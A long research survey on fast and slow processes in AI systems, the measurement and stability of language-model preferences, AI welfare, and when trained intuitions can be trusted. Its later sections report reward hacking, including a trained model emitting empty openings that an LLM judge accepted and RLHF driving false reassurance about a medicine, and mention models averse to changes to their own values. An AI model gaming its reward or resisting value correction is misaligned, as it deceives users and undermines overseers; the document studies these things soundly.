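SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, adds a third part that decides when to use the slow one. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten randomly generated grids. The system had to get from a start square to a goal, but it wasn't given the goal's position or the constraints, which covered certain squares and directions of movement. Each move lost 4 points, breaking a constraint lost 50, and reaching the goal earned 10. Each move also had a one in ten chance of landing the system on a different square from the one it had chosen.

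The fast solver picks the move that has led to the highest average reward in its own past attempts, and moves at random from squares it has never visited. The slow solver gives each available move two scores, one for its quality on the real grid and one for its quality on the same grid without constraints. Its attention switches at random between the two scores. At each moment, it compares every move with the average of the others on the score it is attending to, and adds the difference to a running total for that move. When a move's total passes a threshold, the solver makes that move.

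The fast solver always goes first. A "metacognitive" module, which monitors both solvers, then evaluates the proposed move, the fast solver's confidence and past performance, the points so far and the time left. It calls the slow solver if the expected gain seems worth the time. After a batch of attempts, the module replays some of them with the slow solver alone, and relies on that solver more often if the replays turn out better.

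Over 500 attempts on each grid, the averages were as follows:

| | Points | Moves | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −622 | 21.6 | 26 |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 11.5 | 236 |
| SOFAI | −156 | 16.3 | 100 |

SOFAI lost fewer points than the slow solver in less than half the time, although it took longer routes. The fast solver did poorly partly because it kept repeating its best-known moves and got stuck in loops. When the researchers made it choose at random a quarter of the time, its average improved to −453. With this modified fast solver, SOFAI beat the slow one on all three measures, scoring −122 points in 9.4 moves and 70 milliseconds.

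The result looks less impressive across 60 further comparisons, which varied the fast solver, the number of constraints, the threshold for considering the slow solver, and whether SOFAI replayed old attempts. The slow solver alone had the better average score in 59 of them, while SOFAI was faster in 56. These runs are stronger evidence that SOFAI saves time than that it makes better decisions.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation. The slow solver's two scores are Q-values, which it learns in an initial phase of reinforcement learning on the grid, while the fast solver has only the experience it accumulates during the test. The slow solver may therefore do better because its stored values are better. Nobody tested a fast solver that picks the move with the highest Q-value.

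SOFAI shifted towards fast choices as it gained experience. With the fast solver that never chose at random, this took about 150 attempts. When the researchers raised the setting for how much mistakes mattered from its lowest value to its highest, the slow solver's share of moves rose from 22% to 34%, and broken constraints fell from 1.75 to 0.94 per attempt.

When the module calls the slow solver, it passes on the current square but not the proposed move. The slow solver therefore chooses a move from scratch, replacing the fast response without examining it. Any check happens in the module, which evaluates the proposed move mainly from the record of earlier moves.

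A second version of SOFAI checks the fast response more directly. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes a language model, trained on planning problems, that quickly proposes a whole plan, such as a sequence for restacking blocks. A separate program simulates the plan step by step and calculates the share of goals it achieves. If the share is too low and enough time remains, a conventional planning program takes over. In IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Francesca Rossi, one of SOFAI's designers, says that giving the fast solver criticism of its answers can improve them considerably without using the slow solver.

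### LeCun's two modes

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a more ambitious design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In "Mode-1", the system turns what it perceives into a description of its situation, and a policy turns this directly into an action. In "Mode-2", it proposes a sequence of actions and uses a learned world model to predict the situation after each one. A cost module scores every predicted situation, and the system adjusts the actions to reduce the total:

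total cost = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), where each s is the situation that the world model predicts from the one before it and the action taken

The system then carries out the first action or two, observes what happens, and plans again. Suppose a cleaning robot's policy is to keep cleaning the kitchen floor. The world model predicts that the battery will run out in ten minutes, and the cost module assigns this a cost of 5. Going to the charger first causes a delay, which has a cost of 1, so in Mode-2 the robot goes to charge.

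The cost module combines an "intrinsic cost", which designers set in advance to measure immediate trouble such as damage or a low battery, with a trainable "critic" that predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests that such a machine would have something equivalent to emotions, arising from the intrinsic cost or the critic's anticipation of it. Both are fast, affect-like evaluations. Mode-2 takes several steps because it simulates several situations, but it evaluates each one in a single pass.

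LeCun's paper was a proposal and reported no experiment with the full design. Researchers at Meta later built one part of it. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues used a learned world model to plan the movements of a robot arm. The system scored each plan by the distance between the predicted scene and an image of the goal, so nothing in it corresponded to discomfort. Planning took about 16 seconds per action. At that speed, a robot could plan where to put a cup, but it couldn't react in time to avoid dropping it.

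### Do the marks of each system go together?

In the popular picture, System 1 is fast, effortless, unconscious and able to do many things at once, while System 2 is slow, effortful, conscious and sequential. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that the evidence doesn't show these features clustering into two groups. Roitman summarises the objection by noting that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic.

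David Melnikoff and John Bargh renewed the argument in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), which considers whether a process is intentional, conscious, efficient and controllable. These four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, but a strict two-system theory predicts only two of them. A skilled typist intends to type a word but pays no attention to individual fingers, so typing is both intentional and efficient.

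The "two-step task" that Morris and Cushman describe provides further evidence. A person first chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 80% of the time and a yellow one 20% of the time, and right does the reverse. A second choice on that screen may bring a reward. Suppose someone chooses left, happens to get the yellow screen, and wins. If they rely on stored values, they will tend to choose left again, because it worked. If they plan, they will switch to right, because it usually leads to yellow. People's choices show a mix of stored values and planning.

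Earlier research had found that people plan less in this task when they have to do something else at the same time, which suggested that planning is effortful. *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015) found that the distraction no longer impaired planning when people had practised first. Even while distracted, they still took account of where each option usually led. Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that people can turn the steps of logic into habits through repetition.

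Habit and planning can also work together within one action. *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that goal-directed choice selects an action sequence and habit carries it out. A driver may decide to go to work and then make each turn without deciding again. Morris and Cushman tested in two experiments whether such sequences could explain all habitual behaviour. They found that people use them, but also repeat single actions because those actions were rewarded before. A person who thinks carefully about the first step of a habitual sequence may still ignore what happens during the later ones.

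Evans and Stanovich can accept much of this, because their definition of Type 2 processes relies only on working memory and cognitive decoupling. That definition fits some machines better than the popular list of features does. A chain of thought resembles working memory because it holds intermediate results for later steps. Search and LeCun's Mode-2 resemble decoupling because they evaluate imagined situations without changing the real one. GR00T N1's vision-language module does neither, although it is called System 2.

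### Plans that rest on fast values

A slow, deliberate process may still rely on the fast one. AlphaGo Zero's search usually can't follow a game to its end, so it stops at some position and uses the network's estimate of who is winning. The search adds information because it applies the exact rules of Go and reaches positions that the network didn't evaluate in its first pass. But if the network's estimates are wrong for a type of position, the search will misjudge sequences of moves that lead there.

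In the two-step task, an outdated stored value can lead a planner to the wrong choice. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) describes a common model of how people do the task, in which the planner calculates the value of the first choice from stored, model-free values for the second. Suppose the best options on the yellow and green screens have stored values of 0.7 and 0.4. The planner then values going right at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, and going left at 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. If the yellow option has recently become worse and is really worth 0.2, going right is worth only 0.24 and going left 0.36. The planner still goes right because it uses the old value for the yellow option, even though its arithmetic and its knowledge of the screens are correct.

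More planning can make matters worse when it means picking the best of many uncertain estimates. If 100 possible plans are all worth 0.5, and a value function's errors are independent and typically about 0.1 in either direction, the highest estimate will be around 0.75. A system that picks the plan with that estimate is picking the one whose value was most overestimated. AlphaGo Zero's search reduces this problem by averaging many estimates, but averaging doesn't remove an error they all share.

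Such shared errors occur in very strong programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program of the same general design. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the program evaluated as safe until the ring could no longer be saved. Giving KataGo far more search lowered the opponent's success rate but didn't eliminate the weakness. Human players whom KataGo would easily beat in an ordinary game also learned to use the trick.

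SOFAI's plan simulator avoids this dependence because it applies explicit rules about what each action does. If the language model has learned something false about stacking blocks, that mistake doesn't affect the simulator's rules. But the rules must be complete and correct, and such rules are easier to write for stacking blocks than for working in a kitchen.

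## Do language models have fast preferences of their own?

A Go program's estimate of who is winning can be checked against the game's result. If a language model prefers a kayak to a pet parrot, no comparable result could show that the preference is wrong. Researchers can still test whether the preference is consistent and look inside the model for what produces it.

### From choices to a scale

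Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences with a forced choice. They describe two outcomes, labeled A and B, and ask the model to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes anything, so the measurement takes a single forward pass. If "A" gets 0.6 and "B" gets 0.2, the model prefers A with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. Researchers who can't see these probabilities ask the question many times and count how often the model gives each letter.

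They also swap the two options and average the results, because some models favour a particular letter. A model that always answers "A" picks the kayak 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other, so its average is 50%, which counts as indifference.

The next step is to look for one score per option that predicts all the choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, start from a standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, in which option i has the score θᵢ:

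P(i over j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a parrot in 80% of trials (odds of 4 to 1) and a parrot over $10 in 75% (3 to 1). Each option gets a score, and the difference between two options' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. Only differences matter, so the $10 can have a score of 0. The parrot then gets ln 3 = 1.10, and the kayak gets 1.10 + ln 4 = 2.48. These scores predict odds of 12 to 1 for the kayak over the $10, or 92%, which the researcher can compare with the model's actual choices.

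If the model usually picks the $10 over the kayak instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. When each option in a cycle beats the next 80% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would think the model was indifferent.

### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied forced choices to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked for a one-letter answer, usually ten times per question. They then fitted a "Thurstonian" model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ²:

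P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x with probability Φ(1), or 84%.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, and the fitted utilities predicted choices better as models grew. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems "emerge" in language models as they scale.

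Their most widely quoted results are exchange rates. They fitted a curve U = a · ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of some good, such as N lives saved in a country, and worked out how many units of one good have the same utility as one unit of another. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan had the same utility as roughly 10 in the United States. Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest error in the fitted utilities can change these rates a great deal. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b gives a rate of 10 to 1, while a gap of 1.4 gives only 4 to 1.

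The team tested whether the utilities survived superficial changes. They translated the questions, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long records of software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated throughout. The team also found that models often answer "always A" or "always B" when they have no clear preference, and that treating this as indifference made the utilities fit better. A model can therefore show order effects on close choices and still have real preferences on others. But none of these changes gave the model a different job to do while it answered.

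### The same question inside a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models made choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In a fifth condition, they answered the question on its own. The models could write up to 768 tokens before choosing, so these were not fast responses, but the paper reports the same broad patterns when the experiments were repeated with one-token answers.

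The overall order of 50 outcomes was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The correlation was high largely because the outcomes were so different, since no context is likely to put nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The order of closely ranked outcomes did change with context. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was given seven outcomes that each prevented one death in a different world region. It ranked preventing AI self-modification above six of them when the task was a school essay, above two when it was a video script, and above none in the other contexts.

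Trhlik and colleagues also measured exchange rates, defined as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities with "no change" set to zero. For the median pair, the highest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some ratios changed more than a hundredfold, but a ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero, so the median is better evidence.

A separate test on preferences between countries explains why the earlier robustness checks looked so good. Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 3 of 30.

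The models may have been guessing what a teacher or a Reddit audience would want to read. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in that guess. A user who relies on the choice has the same problem either way, but the distinction matters more to anyone who wants to know whether the preference is the model's own.

Models also differ in how much context changes their choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options in eight scenarios. The share of long-term choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points in some models and barely changed in others.

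### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young asked whether the remaining inconsistencies are just noise around a single ranking. If they are, then when the kayak beats the parrot 80% of the time and the parrot beats the $10 75% of the time, the kayak must beat the $10 at least 80% of the time.

They checked this prediction in seven models with public weights, on four tasks of 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models compared every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random labels. In nearly every case the violations were too large to be noise, and they remained significant within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured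 sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself, an idea that comes from voting theory. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from each of three rankings: kayak, parrot, $10; parrot, $10, kayak; and $10, kayak, parrot. It then picks the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over the $10, and the $10 over the kayak, each two times out of three. Taken together, its answers look incoherent, although each came from a coherent ranking.

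This explanation often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The researchers report an effective number of orderings, which is 2 when two orderings have equal weight and about 1.4 when the weights are 90% and 10%. On the runaway-car task, it was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for people and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 also needed only one ordering for cities and isotopes, but about three for jokes. In tests on artificial data, the method became less accurate at five orderings, so the highest figures are rough.

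The extra orderings aren't necessarily extra sets of values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective 4.9 orderings of American cities by population, even though only one ordering is correct, so its orderings may be several crude ways of guessing. Similar shortcuts could explain the extra orderings in the moral choices.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that the largest models hardly ever produce cycles. But the tests used different models and differed in how hard the options were to compare. It is easy to rank $10, a kayak and an asteroid strike, but much harder to rank three pedestrians.

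### Emotion concepts and choices

We can't tell from a model's choices alone what produced them. Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most direct attempt to find out. It showed that strengthening an internal representation of "blissful" makes an activity more attractive to the model.

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions. For each word, they had the model write short stories in which a character felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each story, averaged it across that emotion's stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. If activity consisted of just two numbers instead of a very long list, and the average was (5, 2) for "blissful" stories and (3, 2) for all emotions, the "blissful" direction would be (2, 0). The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally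 neutral text.

The directions responded to what a text meant as well as to its wording. When a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller, activity along the "terrified" direction was higher if the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. The main axis along which the directions differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

To measure preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities and paired each with every other in both orders, which gave 4,032 questions. They calculated an Elo rating for each activity from the model's one-letter choices. The rating was 2,465 for "Be trusted with something important to someone", 1,374 for formatting data into tables, and 583 for helping to defraud elderly people.

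They then separately asked the model how it would feel about each activity, and measured activation along the emotion directions while it processed the activity's description. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with the Elo ratings at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" direction correlated at −0.74.

A correlation could arise because pleasant descriptions contain both happy words and attractive activities. So the researchers split the activities into two groups of 32 and added an emotion direction to the model's internal activity while it processed the descriptions in one group. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. An option with a 212-point lead wins about 77% of the time, and one that trails by 303 wins about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the directions that correlated most strongly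 with preference in the unaltered model also changed preferences most when added (r = 0.85).

Disruption from the added signal wouldn't by itself explain why each emotion's effect followed its natural correlation so closely. This matters because the signal was strong, at half the typical size of the model's internal activity, and might have disrupted the model in ways that have little to do with how it normally chooses.

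The experiment supports calling these signals affect-like. It is weaker evidence about whether the preference is the model's own, because the directions came from stories about other characters. The model also only reported which of the two activities it would prefer, without doing either one.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what Claude models said they preferred with what they did. The researchers asked the models what they would most like to talk about, then let them move around a virtual building with four rooms. One room held messages on the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. In some conditions, choices carried costs or rewards. Stated preferences and behaviour agreed to a notable degree, more so in some models than in others. But when the researchers reworded a wellbeing questionnaire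 without changing its meaning, the models' answers changed.

### What reasoning does to a preference

If a fast preference reflects something settled in the model, reasoning might leave it unchanged or make it more consistent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested several models with reasoning off and on.

They took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable, which they call a ladder. A model then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. The model should choose a more desirable version over a given alternative at least as often as a less desirable one, so the curve of its choices across the seven versions should never fall. If the model chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48%, the whole curve fails.

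When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. Yet many curves fell at some point along the ladder. The table gives the share of curves that never fell and the share with a statistically clear overall trend.

| | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
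|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning made the three GPT-5.4 models much more consistent by the first measure, helped two other models slightly, and made GLM-4.5-Hybrid less consistent. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions, although *Utility Engineering* would suggest that larger models do better.

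On the other measure, the share of curves with a clear trend, all six models scored lower with reasoning on. A model that rejects all seven versions of a statement passes the first test, because its flat curve never falls. Some of the improvement on that test may come from models ignoring the differences between versions more often when they reasoned. Ignoring the differences can be sensible, as when someone turns down every version of a small gift in order to save a life, but it isn't the same as responding to them correctly. The runs with reasoning also used a different prompt, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning.

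Reasoning helped least where the models were least consistent. In GPT-5.4, the share of curves that never fell rose with reasoning from 56% to 90% for statements about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for statements about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreement about religion in their training texts. If so, a few hundred words of reasoning may not be enough to resolve that disagreement.

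Reasoning can also amplify an irrelevant influence, such as the position of an option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates how strongly position affects the choices of four small models (0 means no effect). When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen 3 8B it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Some written reasoning may only justify a choice already made, since Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes detect a model's decision to use a tool from its internal activity before it wrote anything.

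A model's answers could become more consistent after reasoning because the model worked out what its first preference implied or because it replaced that preference with another, and consistency scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

### When is a preference the system's own?

Suppose a model reliably picks the kayak in one pass, without being asked to think about why. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a reason to satisfy this preference for the model's sake. That is part of the question of whether the model has moral status, meaning that its interests count in their own right.

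Hedonists about wellbeing hold that only pleasure and suffering make things go better or worse for someone. For them, a preference matters as a clue to what its owner would enjoy. Whether a model has wellbeing to protect depends on whether it feels pleasure or suffering, however consistent or inconsistent its choices are. Hedonists would therefore need evidence that some of the model's states feel good or bad. Measurements of consistency are mostly irrelevant to this, and so is the finding that a "blissful" signal changes choices, because an unfelt signal could do the same.

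The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to have friends, not just the experience of having them. If they are right, more than experience matters to how well a life goes. But the people in the example are conscious, so it doesn't follow that things can go well or badly for something that has no experiences.

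On a desire-based view, getting what one wants is good for one in itself. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) notes that many people regard consciousness as enough for moral status, but that it may not be necessary, and gives the satisfaction of desires as another possible ground. If that is right, a model with desires could have interests without feeling anything. The stability of those desires would then be central, because someone who wanted to satisfy Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference about AI self-modification would have to decide whether the school essay or the video script revealed it. Agreement between words and behaviour, and a willingness to give something up, would count in favour of a real desire. Tagliabue and Dung treat the satisfaction of preferences as a possible measure of welfare for this reason, but accept that their results are weak evidence on stricter views,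 which may require consciousness or a particular internal structure.

The philosopher Warren Quinn raised a serious difficulty for this view. He imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good about a radio being on. It is hard to believe that bringing him more radios would benefit him. A model's disposition to produce the letter "A" might be like this, especially as the model has to give a letter in a forced-choice format whether or not it prefers anything. Defenders of desire-based views can reply that a real desire involves more than a disposition to act, for instance seeing its object as good in some way. They then have to say what would count as this further element in a language model, and whether an affect-like signal would be enough.

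A third approach is to check whether the system endorses its preference. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he has but doesn't accept as his own. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. If a model has no attitude toward its own preferences, its fast preferences are like a wanton's.

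*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes three levels of agency. Intentional agents pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. Reflective agents can also endorse those states, and rational agents can assess them. It argues that each level could plausibly be enough for moral status, even without consciousness. It doesn't claim that reflection is necessary for moral status. That claim would be hard to accept, because babies and most animals can suffer but probably don't examine their desires.

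*Utility Engineering* reports something close to a test of models' attitudes towards their own preferences. The researchers took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked clearly, then had it evaluate a future in which its ranking was reversed. Larger models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers measured this aversion with the same forced choices they used to measure the preferences, so it does not clearly show that the models endorse them. In experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, outcomes concerning the model itself, including preventing a change to its values, moved by an average of 2.7 places out of 50 between contexts.

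Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and asked what gives it any special authority. The objection applies with some force to a language model. If someone asks the model to answer in one token whether it endorses its preference for the kayak, "yes" is another fast response, as open to framing effects as the first. A long written endorsement may be no better if the model would have defended the parrot just as readily. It would be stronger evidence if a model examined a record of its own choices, rejected a preference it found there, and then chose differently in new contexts without being reminded of its decision.

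## Can training make a fast response trustworthy?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. Though known for opposite views of expert intuition, they agreed in their joint 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must provide valid cues, meaning signs reliably connected with what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, later described a consensus that expertise emerges only under such conditions.

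Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The nurses could do this because infection changes how a baby looks and behaves, and they had seen enough sick babies to learn the signs.

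A stock trader gets plenty of practice and daily feedback, but can learn little from either. If buyers could predict from public information that a share would rise, they would already have pushed up its price. Some traders succeed by luck and come to feel skilled.

The trader may feel as sure as the nurse because, as Kahneman and Klein argue, confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, even when that information is poor. They recommend judging an intuition by the environment in which it is made and by the person's history of learning. They also warn that skill in one task may not extend to another. For example, a financial analyst may be good at predicting a firm's commercial success but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

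### The two conditions in a trained network

The first condition applies to networks too. If nothing in the input predicts the outcome, more training won't help, and it may lead the network to learn false patterns. Suppose 1,000 worthless rules each predict whether a share will rise or fall on each of 20 days. About 21 will be right on at least 15 days by chance. A network that learns one of these rules will be at least 75% accurate on its training data but no better than chance on new data.

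But networks may get more out of weak cues than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of formulas. The formulas did better in about half of the studies and worse in only eight. A formula can detect a weak cue and use it the same way every time, while people give different answers to the same case on different days. The formulas were still often wrong, so an automated judgement may need checking even when it is better than an expert's.

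Networks can easily get more practice than any nurse, but good feedback is harder to provide, because designers have to choose it and it can mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm it, without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he was predicting. A similar error could occur in an online shop's recommendation system if it learned from sales. Products it put at the top of the page would sell partly because they were there, and training would treat those sales as evidence that the recommendations were good.

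### Railton's lawyer and Greene's rats

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, made a philosophical case for trusting learned feelings. He argued that affect is a flexible learning system that builds and keeps updating an evaluation of a person's situation, and he rejected the view that gut reactions are fixed, "button-pushing" responses.

His main example is a lawyer defending a client accused of murder. Her evidence is strong, but she senses she isn't reaching the jury. Her unease grows until she drops her usual detached style and speaks from the heart, and she wins. She couldn't have explained the feeling at first, but years of dealing with people had taught her to respond to real signs.

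Railton also discusses a story in which a brother and sister sleep together once, using contraception, and no harm follows. People condemn them but struggle to say why, and some psychologists take this as a sign that the reaction is irrational. Railton replies that the pair took a reckless risk with their relationship. A feeling that responds to that risk can be sound even if things turn out well.

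Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, accepted that intuitions can be smart in this way, but argued that they need good data and a good trainer. Good data is experience representative of the problems to come. A good trainer gives feedback that matches the values of whoever will judge the results. In his example, learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. The instructor must also know which fish are worth catching.

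Greene's best-known case is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people recoil at pushing him. In ordinary life, violence like this nearly always makes things worse, so the feeling rests on good evidence. But in this story pushing him kills one person and saves five, and the feeling doesn't adjust. Greene says you can override the horror but can't make it disappear. He distinguishes between flexibility during learning, which may draw on a lifetime of experience, and flexibility at the moment of choice.

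In a case Railton devised, someone saves a busload of people by pushing an innocent person into a terrorist carrying a bomb. Most of the people he informally asked approved, so people may be responding to more than the act of pushing. Greene suspects that people still feel the horror but can override it more easily. Railton (2017) has also argued that moral learning builds models of the world, which would make intuition more flexible than a stored value. Greene allows that some intuitions may work this way, but points out that our sense of grammar is hard to change on demand. If a rule of English changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong.

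Railton and Greene agree about most of the mechanism. Railton accepts that unrepresentative or biased experience leads to biased responses. Greene thinks this deserves more emphasis because the moral questions that most need answering are the ones that divide groups, and each group rewards its members for different reactions. Another reply to Railton, *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, argues that philosophers who rely on an intuition still owe reasons for trusting it, even if sophisticated learning produced it.

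Networks trained by reward give each side some support. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to recognise strong positions in Go without anyone listing what makes them strong, much as Railton's lawyer learned to read a jury. Railton (2020) suggests in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that artificial systems might learn ethically relevant features of situations much as language models learn grammar from text without explicit rules.

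Greene's worry about data also has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped skilfully over the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the far right. The reward had been correct throughout, but nothing in the training levels distinguished getting the coin from going right.

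### When the reward is a stand-in

Greene illustrates a bad trainer with a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison it can't taste. Every meal feels like a success, so practice strengthens the habit that is killing the rat. Planning won't save it either, unless its model of the world includes the poison.

Engineers face this problem whenever they can't measure what they want and reward a measurable substitute, or proxy, instead. Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. Many reward models score an answer in a single pass, so developers are using one network's fast responses to train another's.

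Suppose a user asks whether a herbal remedy is safe with a certain medicine, and the true answer is that nobody knows. Before training, the language model says so 60% of the time and wrongly reassures the user 40% of the time. Raters who can't check the facts prefer the reassuring answer in 70% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its score is then ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher. A common training method rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and its ideal result is

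new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the odds of the false answer rise from 0.67 to 1.56, which is a probability of 61%. If β is 0.2, the odds are multiplied by about 69, and the model gives the false answer 98% of the time. The raters' preference was mild, and nothing in the evidence about the remedy changed. The 98% shows how hard training pushed, so a gate that exempts confident answers from checking would let this one through. Asking the same reward model for a second opinion would also confirm the mistake.

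In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the score it gave kept rising, but the score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell.

Recent reward models still have such gaps. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that judge whether an answer matches a reference solution. In one of their training runs, the model being trained stopped solving problems and produced only short openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge accepted as correct. The worst of the other judges they tested accepted such empty answers up to 80% of the time. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025)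 tested reward models on new, harder comparisons, and scores averaged about 20 percentage points lower than on the earlier version of the test.

Training two systems on the same feedback may not make them judge alike. Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Llama favoured words about personal agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words about connection to others. The difference remained when the two were trained in the same way on the same preference data.

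### Search, imitate, search again

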